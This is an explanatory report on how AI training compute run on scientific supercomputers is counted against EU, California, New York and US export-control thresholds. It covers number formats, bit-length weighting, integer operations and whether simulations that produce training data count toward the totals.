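# Counting AI training compute on scientific supercomputers against legal and proposed thresholds

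## Operation thresholds and the machines they are applied to

An AI model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train it. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have set thresholds for training compute. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. Some campaigners instead want a cap that nobody may exceed.

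Regulators chose training compute partly because developers can work it out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. The Commission considers it useful because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate.

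Governments also own some of the world's fastest computers, which they built for science. These machines have published ratings too, but the ratings measure speed in a kind of arithmetic that AI training mostly avoids. Converting a rating into the total used in legal thresholds takes several steps, and the first is to distinguish operations per second from total operations.

### A total and a speed

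A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, roughly as in scientific notation. FLOP is also the unit for the total number of these steps, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. A computer that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, performs 10^18 × 10^7 = 10^25 FLOP.

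Whether a machine rated at 10^18 FLOP/s comes near a threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how long it runs. A machine a tenth as fast would reach the same threshold after running at full speed for a little over three years.

Common usage blurs the difference between a total number of operations and a speed in operations per second. The law firm Pinsent Masons uses "FLOPS" for the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is a total, while Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* defines an "exaflop" as a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. A reader who mistook the EU threshold for a speed would conclude that it is about 4.5 million times the score of the fastest machine on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

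### Number formats

The multiplication above also counts every operation equally, although operations can use numbers stored in more or fewer bits. The 64-bit format, FP64, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, holds two or three, and the 8-bit formats known as FP8 hold about one. Numbers with fewer bits need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. On many AI chips, the top speed roughly doubles from 16 bits to 8.

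Simulation often needs the long format because rounding errors build up. A climate model moves the state of the atmosphere forward in many small steps, each computed from the one before, so a rounding error in one step affects all the later ones. Some equations also require subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which cancels their leading digits. If the numbers had only three digits to begin with, the result is mostly error.

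Training tolerates coarse rounding better than simulation does. Each adjustment to the model's parameters is based on a small random sample of the data, so it is already a noisy estimate, and rounding adds a little more noise. Developers usually keep the few quantities that are sensitive to rounding, such as long running sums, in 32 bits. The two kinds of work do not divide cleanly by precision, though. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) describes mixed-precision calculations as crucial for both AI and scientific simulation.

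A machine therefore has a different speed for each format, and the one in the headlines is the FP64 speed.

### The lines in force and proposed

The EU has two thresholds. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51 of the AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is in the guidelines and helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

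The European Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP after examining eight models of roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different figure during the public consultation. Its earlier set of examples included several smaller runs by academic groups, which are among the main users of public supercomputers, and by research non-profits. The Commission dropped these runs as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

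Both EU thresholds allow exceptions. The lower one is indicative, and there can be exceptions on either side of it. For example, the Commission describes a speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and generates text. It meets the criterion, but it is not a general-purpose AI model if it can only transcribe speech well. The upper threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

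The two American state laws use a larger number and treat it differently. The enacted text of *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the number is part of the definition, there is no presumption to rebut. A foundation model must also be trained on a broad data set, be designed for general output, and be adaptable to many tasks. This condition matters to supercomputer centres because a protein-folding model could pass 10^26 operations and still not qualify as a foundation model.

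The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same number and nearly the same wording. Both states count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

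The figure of 10^26 had appeared earlier in federal policy. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to determine which models could assist malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary did so, a model had to meet two conditions to be covered: a total of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, and a training cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the order as defunct.

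| Rule | Line | What it counts | Consequence of passing it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 | FLOP in training, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Model normally counts as general-purpose | Published July 2025; not binding, but the basis for enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", in floating-point operations | Presumption of systemic risk | In force; number unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 |
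| California SB 53 | 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations", later fine-tuning included | Foundation model becomes a "frontier model" | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, cyber provision | 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations", on a cluster above a set speed | Model counts as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity | Defunct |

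Proposals for caps come from outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an international agreement that would limit training compute, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for a limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Caps and thresholds require the same arithmetic, but errors near a cap have more serious consequences. A laboratory that undercounts by half may miss a filing if it is near a threshold, but will have trained a prohibited model if it is near a cap.

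### The review of the EU threshold

The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold is the most likely to change soon. Article 51 makes the Commission responsible for amending it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it out of date. The Commission would do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that leaves the rest of the law unchanged. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also states that the initial threshold "should be adjusted over time".

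Progress on updating the compute threshold has been slow, at least in public. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note, first seen by the news service MLex, that made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

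The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, includes that summer's Digital Omnibus amendments and keeps the threshold at 10^25 operations. That threshold was still in place when the Commission gained its power to fine providers on 2 August. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a given model meets the definition.

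The thresholds may change, so it is better for a supercomputer centre to record how many operations a training run used, with the margin of error, than to record that the run was "below the threshold".

### The five exascale machines

An exascale machine sustains at least 10^18 FLOP/s in FP64 on HPL, the benchmark the TOP500 uses to rank supercomputers. HPL measures how long a machine takes to solve a large system of linear equations. The November 2026 list has five exascale machines, in the same order as in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

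LineShine, the fastest, is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, one of the Chinese state centres that serve universities, public agencies and companies. Three of the others belong to the US Department of Energy. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, comes under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, come under the department's Office of Science. Researchers compete for time on them to work on fusion, materials, astrophysics and, increasingly, AI. The fifth, JUPITER Booster in Germany, only just belongs in this group, with a score of 1.000 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates it for EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing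 programme. The reasons for building it included climate simulation and training AI models.

Four of the five machines get most of their speed from accelerators, chips of the same general type as those in commercial AI data centres. JUPITER uses Nvidia's GH200, which pairs a processor with a Hopper-generation graphics chip. Hopper chips have been widely used for AI training in recent years. LineShine has no accelerators and runs only on conventional processors.

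AI training on such machines is a practical question in the United States. An executive order published in the Federal Register established the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out. The order requires the Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, to put its computing resources for the mission on a single platform.

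These five are not the largest AI computers in the world. Tom's Hardware counted only 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The number is low because most new hardware now goes to commercial AI data centres, whose owners seldom submit a score. Tom's Hardware also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s, the Hopper chip in its stand-alone form. The five machines' operators publish chip types, core counts, power draw and measured speed, so outsiders know far more about a machine like Frontier than about a typical commercial cluster.

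Dividing a threshold by a machine's benchmark score gives the wrong time for almost any real training run. Frontier scored 1.353 exaFLOP/s, and at that rate it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about 7.4 million seconds, or 86 days. But the score is for 64-bit arithmetic, while a training run would mostly use 16 bits or fewer, which has a much higher peak speed, and would achieve only part of that peak. The run might also use only a fraction of the machine, and some of its hours might go to work that the law does not count. Comparing a run with a threshold therefore requires information about the machine, the job and the rule.

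## Which operations count, and whether precision matters

A regulator has to decide whether an 8-bit multiplication counts as much toward a model's training compute as a 64-bit one, and the decision can determine whether a run exceeds a threshold. Many AI chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so under a rule that ignores number formats, an 8-bit run can have about twice the training compute of a 16-bit run that uses the same chips for the same number of hours.

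### Equal counting

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers count every operation as one, whatever its floating-point precision and whichever method they use to estimate the total, so an FP8 multiplication adds as much as an FP64 multiplication.

Almost all of these operations come from matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds up the products. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, even if the chip does both in one step. Training also includes smaller jobs, such as rescaling the output of a layer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises developers who count operations from a model's design to leave these jobs out because they add so little. An estimate based on the number of chips and the hours they ran includes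 them automatically.

### Weighting by bit length

American controls on chip exports use a different rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rates each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically perform. Each step computes A × B + C and by convention counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. For example, if a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits, the bit length is 8.

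A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the main control levels, if it can perform 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If its number formats give different TPP values, the exporter uses the highest. Peak rates that rely on skipping zeros do not count. As of August 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security rules require licence applicants to state the total TPP of the AI chips they want to export.

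The US export definition of a supercomputer applies the same weighting without naming it. As KPMG quotes it, the definition covers a system that delivers 100 petaFLOP/s (10^17 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within a set volume. The two figures are equal when each is multiplied by its number of bits.

TPP measures speed, but its weighting can also apply to a total operation count. A developer would multiply the number of operations in each format by its bit length, add the results, and divide by a reference length to convert back to ordinary operations. With 16 bits as the reference, an FP8 operation counts as a half and an FP64 operation as four.

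Weighting operations by bit length greatly changes comparisons between AI systems and scientific machines. R&D World objected to comparing an AI system's 42.5 exaFLOP/s in FP8 with a scientific machine's 2 exaFLOP/s in FP64, which makes the AI system look 21 times as fast. With that weighting, it is about 2.7 times as fast.

### Converting to a reference chip

Researchers often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does in its estimate of the world's total. The Commission's guidelines put the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is its 16-bit rate. One H100 running at that rate for a year would perform 3.1 × 10^22 operations, so the EU threshold of 10^25 would take about 320 H100-years to reach at peak speed.

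Converting other chips to H100-equivalents requires choosing a number format. Google's Ironwood chip peaks at 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, according to R&D World. Dividing that by the H100's 16-bit rate gives 4.7 H100s per Ironwood chip, and weighting by bit length reduces this to 2.3. A limit in H100-equivalents is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies the format.

TPP and H100-equivalents can correspond closely. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the allowance was almost exactly 1,700 H100s.

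### The 64-bit measure for supercomputers

Export officials faced the problem of short number formats long before AI training became a concern. From 1991 to 2006, the United States rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, which counted operations on short numbers. Meanwhile, cheap microprocessors gained fast short-number instructions for multimedia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimated that counting these operations overstated a system's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

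The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), an exporter multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit rate by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 for any other processor. The exporter then adds up the results.

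A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors, each capable of 5.2 billion operations per second, rated 1.6 "weighted teraFLOPS", above the control level of 0.75. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic rates zero, regardless of its speed at other operations.

In 2006, officials excluded operations below 64-bit precision because the work that worried them, such as weapons simulation, required higher precision. AI training mainly uses lower-precision operations, so a 64-bit measure would miss nearly all of the work.

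### One run under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10^25 operations, all of them in FP8.

| Rule | Weight of one FP8 operation | Total | Compared with 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal counting | 1 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| Bit-length weighting, 16-bit reference | 8/16 | 0.8 × 10^25 | Below |
| Bit-length weighting, 64-bit reference | 8/64 | 0.2 × 10^25 | Below |
| 64-bit operations only | 0 | 0 | Below |

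Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is above the EU threshold. The guidelines allow a 30% error in the reported estimate, but a true figure 30% lower would still be above the threshold, at 1.12 × 10^25. The choice of counting rule matters more here than the permitted error.

The weighted total also depends on the reference bit length, which no AI threshold specifies. Sixteen bits is a natural choice because training has usually used 16-bit formats, but a supercomputer centre used to FP64 could choose 64 bits, which would make the total a quarter as large.

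Real runs mix formats, which makes weighting even harder. If a quarter of the operations in this example used BF16 and the rest FP8, the weighted total with a 16-bit reference would be exactly 1.0 × 10^25. The developer would need a reliable record of how much work used each format to know whether the run had passed the threshold. If all operations count equally, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 for any mixture. A centre that records its operations by format can calculate either total later.

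### The argument for equal counting

The Commission's guidelines state the rule without arguing for it. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because the threshold is meant to identify models that are likely to be highly capable, and they argue that number format makes little difference to the capabilities of two models with the same number of training operations. If that empirical premise is right, a rule that gave the two models different totals would separate models that the law should treat alike.

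The premise about purpose fits the AI Act, under which a model above the threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities". The empirical premise is less secure. Erben and colleagues claim, without citing an experiment, that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. This is plausible because training tolerates coarse rounding, but it may not hold at 8 or 4 bits, since a 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values.

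Developers have tested the shorter formats. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplication in training its V3 model, released in 2024. It reported that in trials on smaller models, training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), mostly in a 4-bit format, with benchmark scores close to those of an FP8 version.

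These results support counting operations equally at precisions down to 8 bits and, more tentatively, down to 4. Nvidia sells chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, so independent replication would be useful. Both companies also kept the steps most sensitive to rounding in longer formats, so the results do not show that a 4-bit operation can replace a 16-bit one everywhere.

Equal counting also has a practical advantage. A developer who counts operations from a model's design needs its size and the amount of training data, but not the number format. The format does matter for an estimate from chips and hours, because the developer has to use the chip's peak rate for that format. Using the H100's 16-bit peak for the FP8 run above would give 0.8 × 10^25, which is also the bit-weighted total, so the error could be mistaken for a deliberate conversion.

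When several programs share a chip using different formats and monitoring tools cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the shortest format. That format has the highest peak, so this cautious method will tend to overestimate.

### What shorter formats buy

The main objection to counting operations equally at every precision is that operations in shorter formats take less energy and time. In their MIT course slides *Memory and Evaluation Metrics*, Emer and Sze (2026) reproduce estimates from 2014 in which a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The 16-bit versions use 1.5 picojoules, about a third as much.

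Fetching a 32-bit number from main memory uses 640 picojoules, far more than the arithmetic. Shorter numbers take less energy to fetch too, roughly in proportion to their length, because fewer bits have to move.

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore perform more operations each time training moves to a shorter number format. If operations count equally at every precision, a threshold of 10^25 operations becomes cheaper to reach, and in time it will cover developers with much smaller budgets than legislators had in mind.

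Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. If an FP8 operation contributes as much to training as a BF16 operation, a developer who performs twice as many has done twice as much training, and the total should double. The falling cost of operations is then a reason to raise the threshold from time to time, as the AI Act allows, rather than to change how operations are counted.

The objection is stronger when training compute is used as a proxy for money or hardware. Erben and colleagues themselves list the link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds, because it directs regulation towards the developers with the most resources. Counting operations equally at every precision weakens that link each time a new number format is introduced.

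It also makes a run harder to check from outside. Suppose an inspector knows that a laboratory used 7,500 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak rate, but does not know the number format. The run would total 0.77 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic but about 1.5 × 10^25 in FP8, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. The bit-weighted total is 0.77 × 10^25 either way, because FP8 doubles the speed but halves the weight of each operation.

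Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is therefore the better rule for thresholds that target capability and apply to developers who keep their own records. Weighting operations by bit length is more useful under a cap, where inspectors may have only the hardware to work from. However, a cap on bit-weighted operations would allow twice as many operations in FP8 as in BF16, which is a large concession if FP8 training is as good as it appears to be.

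### Integer operations

The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the California and New York laws count "integer or floating-point operations". Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. It sets no minimum number of bits, so FP8 and FP4 operations qualify. Integer operations do not, because integers have no exponent.

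The difference between the EU and American definitions has no effect on almost all current training, since the common formats are floating-point. It would matter for a model trained mainly in 8-bit integers, because the EU definition, read literally, would exclude most of the operations, while the American definitions would include them. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must count "all operations" equally, but the same sentence also refers to floating-point precision, and the total is still measured in FLOP. A developer could not rely on the gap with much confidence, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

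The American wording, by contrast, is too broad. A literal count would include integer operations that are not training in any useful sense, such as those a computer constantly performs to work out where in memory the next number is or how many times it has repeated a step.

Export officials have already faced this problem. Their October 2022 chip controls used a measure of trillions of "operations" per second. One company complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another pointed out that a reference to "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations could cover any data processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that its measure was ambiguous and in 2023 limited it to multiply-accumulate steps on either integers or floating-point numbers.

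The same limit would work for training compute. A developer would count the multiplications and additions in the model's matrix arithmetic, in any format, and leave out the computer's housekeeping operations. For ordinary runs, this gives almost the same total as the usual floating-point count. Neither state's definition of a frontier model states this limit, so a developer close to 10^26 should record which integer operations the total includes.

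### FP64 results from 8-bit integers

In scientific computing, the operations a chip performs can differ greatly from those the programmer asked for. Chips designed for AI devote most of their circuitry to short number formats, and some have little FP64 hardware. The Ozaki scheme uses the fast short-format units to produce FP64 results.

The method resembles long multiplication. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, and a signed 8-bit integer holds seven bits besides its sign, so the software cuts each FP64 number into eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of the other would take 64 multiplications, but the least significant products fall below the precision of the final result, so the software skips them and does only 36. It then scales the products and adds them up.

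Each FP64 multiplication and addition now takes 36 pairs of 8-bit operations, so for a job that needs 10^23 operations in FP64, the chip performs about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit integers. If all operations count equally, the total could be either number, depending on whether the developer counts the FP64 results or the integer steps. Weighting operations by bit length reduces the gap from a factor of 36 to 4.5. The integer steps would all count under a literal reading of the American definitions, but not under a literal reading of the EU definition.

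In its guide to adjusted peak performance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to count the rate at which results become visible to the programmer and to ignore intermediate results. Applied to the Ozaki scheme, this precedent gives 10^23. It does not settle the matter, because the bureau also wanted ratings to be independent of software, and the scheme's emulation is done in software. The closest case in the guide is reconfigurable chips, which may have no floating-point circuits until someone programs them in. The bureau expected manufacturers to rate these chips from experience of what they could do once programmed.

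Counting results is also better than counting small steps for training compute. The number of small steps depends on the software version, and newer variants of the scheme need fewer of them. Extra steps do not make a model learn more. The choice will seldom affect whether a language model passes a threshold, since language models do not need FP64. However, a supercomputer centre that reads totals from hardware counters could get a misleading figure, particularly when one job combines simulation with training.

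### Networks with one-bit weights

BitNet, a language model design by Microsoft researchers, restricts most of the model's weights to +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a weight at most changes the sign of the other number, so the chip only needs to add and subtract.

Training a conventional language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Erben and colleagues suggest that BitNet's efficiency could lower this figure to as little as 0.16. They derived the 0.16 from energy use, although they advise developers to count the operations actually performed. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they compare 7.66 picojoules for conventional 16-bit arithmetic with 0.20 for BitNet. Dividing six by the ratio of the two, 38.3, gives about 0.16.

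That figure does not count operations. An 8-bit addition uses much less energy than a 16-bit multiplication, but each counts as one operation if all operations are counted equally. The footnote with the derivation also describes the result as a formula for inference (running a finished model), although six is the coefficient for training.

A direct count gives a much higher number, about four operations per parameter and token. The six operations are three multiplications and three additions: one pair to compute the model's output, one to pass the error back through the network, and one to work out how each weight should change. One-bit weights remove the multiplication from the first two pairs but not from the last, which multiplies inputs by errors and does not involve the weights.

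The difference can decide a model's legal status. A run that totals 3 × 10^25 operations under the conventional formula would total 2 × 10^25 with a coefficient of four, which is still twice the EU threshold. With a coefficient of 0.16, it would total 8 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. Developers usually train such networks on ordinary accelerators, which multiply by +1 or −1 as they would by any other number. The chip therefore performs all six operations, and an estimate based on chips and hours will include them.

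Under bit-length weighting, each of these operations would have a length of 8 bits rather than one, because BitNet's inputs have 8 bits and the export formula uses the longer of the two numbers in a multiplication. Some other experimental networks use one-bit inputs as well as one-bit weights, so a processor can handle 64 input-weight pairs with a single bitwise instruction. Counting instructions instead of pairs would make the total 64 times smaller. Counting pairs is consistent with the treatment of every other format, where an instruction that multiplies many numbers at once counts as many operations.

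## Which work on a science machine counts as training

A scientific simulation can use 10^25 operations without training a model. It starts from known equations, such as those for charged particles in a magnetic field, and calculates what follows from them. In training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters until the model's output fits a set of data. A training threshold applies to that adjustment and any supporting work the regulator includes. The total operations a supercomputer performs in a year are therefore only an upper limit on the training it could have done.

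A science centre has to classify its jobs by what they computed, because a job's size does not show whether it was training. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat prolonged use of tens of thousands of linked accelerators as evidence of a large training run. They had cloud companies in mind, and the inference would fail at a science centre, where simulations can use as many. *The Artificial Scientist* (Kelling, Bolea and colleagues, 2025) reports a plasma simulation that ran on 36,864 of Frontier's graphics chips, spread over 9,216 nodes (the individual computers that make up the machine).

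### Two tests for inclusion

The European Commission defines training compute differently for each of its thresholds. For 10^23, developers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, they count "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. The wider definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act. The text on the Commission's website gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data is generated by a computer rather than written by people or recorded by instruments.

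Developers may leave the following out of the count for 10^25:

- evaluations and other "purely diagnostic processes"
- experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans", and failed attempts to generate data
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers
- the training of parent models, whose outputs the new model learns to imitate

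They may also leave out the compute used to recalculate intermediate results to save memory. The Commission notes that the list may change as technology develops.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. The test is meant to separate work that serves one model from resources that could serve any model, such as a standard data set.

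One example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the result took about 10^11, so the search used roughly 540 times as many operations as the training. All of the search counts as training compute because the positions it produced depended on the program's skill at the time and would be much less useful for training a different model.

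A developer near an EU threshold should follow the Commission's rule, because the study is outside advice. The two questions can still help where a law is less detailed. The California and New York laws, for example, leave open whether producing training data counts.

At a science centre, the two tests give these results for the 10^25 threshold:

| Work | Commission's rule | Erben and colleagues' test |
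| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation that produces unpublished training data | Probably counts, but the wording is unclear | Does not count |
| Simulation that produces public training data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Simulation that the model steers during training | Probably counts, with the same doubt | Arguably counts |
| Training a network to replace part of a solver | Counts | Counts |
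| Running the solver with the finished network | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a weather or protein model | Counts as training, but the model is normally outside the EU rules | Counts as training |

### Simulations that produce training data

The tests differ most over simulations that a laboratory runs to produce training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose science assistant with 6 × 10^24 operations, and some of the training data comes from unpublished simulations that took another 5 × 10^24, or about 43 days at Frontier's benchmark speed. The model is well below the EU threshold unless the simulations count, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and put it above.

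Erben and colleagues would exclude the simulations because anyone could store the output and later train another model on it. They therefore regard producing it as closer to building a data set than to training. They also worry about fairness between a company that generates data itself and one that acquires the same data elsewhere. Finally, they point out that the compute used to produce a sample depends on how many others the developer rejected, which an outsider cannot see.

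The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples they reject. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The instruction covers synthetic data that isn't public, regardless of who made it, so a developer who buys such data would apparently need an operation count from the seller.

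The exemption for public data is harder to defend, because a model learns the same thing from a data set whether or not other people can download it. The exemption therefore does not fit a threshold meant to track capability. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A science centre benefits whenever it publishes its simulation results, as many do. The guidelines do not specify when the data must be published, and a laboratory close to the threshold could publish its data just to lower the count.

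Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their position conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The guidelines also count it, so the Commission would have to change its approach to follow the study's recommendation.

It is less clear whether the Commission's rule covers simulations. Under the guidelines, developers should count the "forward passes" (runs of a neural network from input to output) used to generate private synthetic data. The phrase fits text written by a language model, but a conventional plasma or climate simulation has no forward passes. Read narrowly, the instruction therefore covers only data generated by neural networks, though the Commission has not taken this position. The general rule, to count all compute that contributes to capabilities, still seems to include simulations, and the recital does not limit synthetic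 data to the output of neural networks.

The recital also limits the count to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Many simulation archives are older than the models trained on them, and researchers made them to study the climate or a new material. The compute used to make these archives contributed to the models' capabilities, but nobody intended it to, so the recital's wording favours leaving it out. The compute for a simulation that a laboratory ordered for a particular training run is much harder to exclude.

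Some scientific models are still too small for it to matter which work counts as training. *SupraTITO* (2026), which describes a model that generates the movements of molecular assemblies, puts the final training run at about 1,300 H100 hours. Even at the H100's full 16-bit speed, that is less than 5 × 10^21 operations, about a twentieth of the lower EU threshold. Conventional simulation of the molecules took about two hours per system, so the compute needed for a simulated data set would depend mainly on how many systems it covered.

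### Training while the simulation runs

Large simulations can produce more data than a centre can store. Kelling and colleagues calculate that their plasma code, on a quarter of Frontier, would generate a petabyte (a million gigabytes) each time step. So they sent data straight from the simulation to a neural network, which trained on it while the simulation continued. On each node, four of the eight graphics dies (the units that software treats as separate GPUs) ran the simulation and the other four trained the network.

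*The Recycler* (Rao, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to many simulations at once. Each simulation modeled a laser pulse that passes through plasma and accelerates electrons. It ran on four Frontier nodes and supplied data to one graphics die, where a copy of the network learned to fill in missing parts of the electric and magnetic fields. The copies regularly averaged their updates, so together they trained one model.

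In the largest job, 256 simulations occupied 1,024 nodes and training occupied 32. Science centres record machine time in node-hours, one node for one hour. If the job had run to its five-hour limit, it would have used 5,280 node-hours, 5,120 for simulation and 160, or 3%, for training. Even with all 1,056 nodes running at Frontier's benchmark speed for that long, it would have performed only about 3 × 10^21 operations. The network is far below any threshold, but in a much larger project with the same split, crossing one would depend on whether simulation counted as training.

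Whether the simulations count under Erben and colleagues' test depends on who or what chooses their settings. Rao and colleagues' software drew the laser's strength, width and focus at random for each simulation, and started a new simulation whenever one finished. The model's state had no influence on the data, so the simulations do not count. Rao and colleagues also describe a version in which the model identifies gaps in what it has learned and selects the next simulations. Erben and colleagues list this process, called active learning, among those that count. If every node performed operations at the same rate, counting the simulations would make the compute total 33 times as large, with no change in the hardware or the physics.

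Even then, there is a good argument against counting the simulations, because a correct simulation of a laser pulse is equally valid for any model, however its settings were chosen, whereas AlphaGo Zero's positions were of little use to other models. Erben and colleagues' question about the model's current state suggests counting steered simulations, but they ask it because such inputs cannot easily serve other models, and that reason suggests leaving these simulations out. One compromise would be to count the operations the model uses to choose the settings but not the simulation that follows. The study does not go into this much detail, so a centre that uses steering should report its total both with and without the simulations.

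The reuse argument also weakens when nobody keeps the data. Each of Rao and colleagues' simulations saved 11 snapshots, totaling 138 gigabytes, which later stages of training could read from disk. Saving all the simulation's output would have taken 138 terabytes, a thousand times as much, so the rest was discarded after use. The Commission's exemption for public data cannot apply to data that no longer exists. If simulations count at all, a laboratory that trains on streamed results must include simulations it could have left out by publishing those results.

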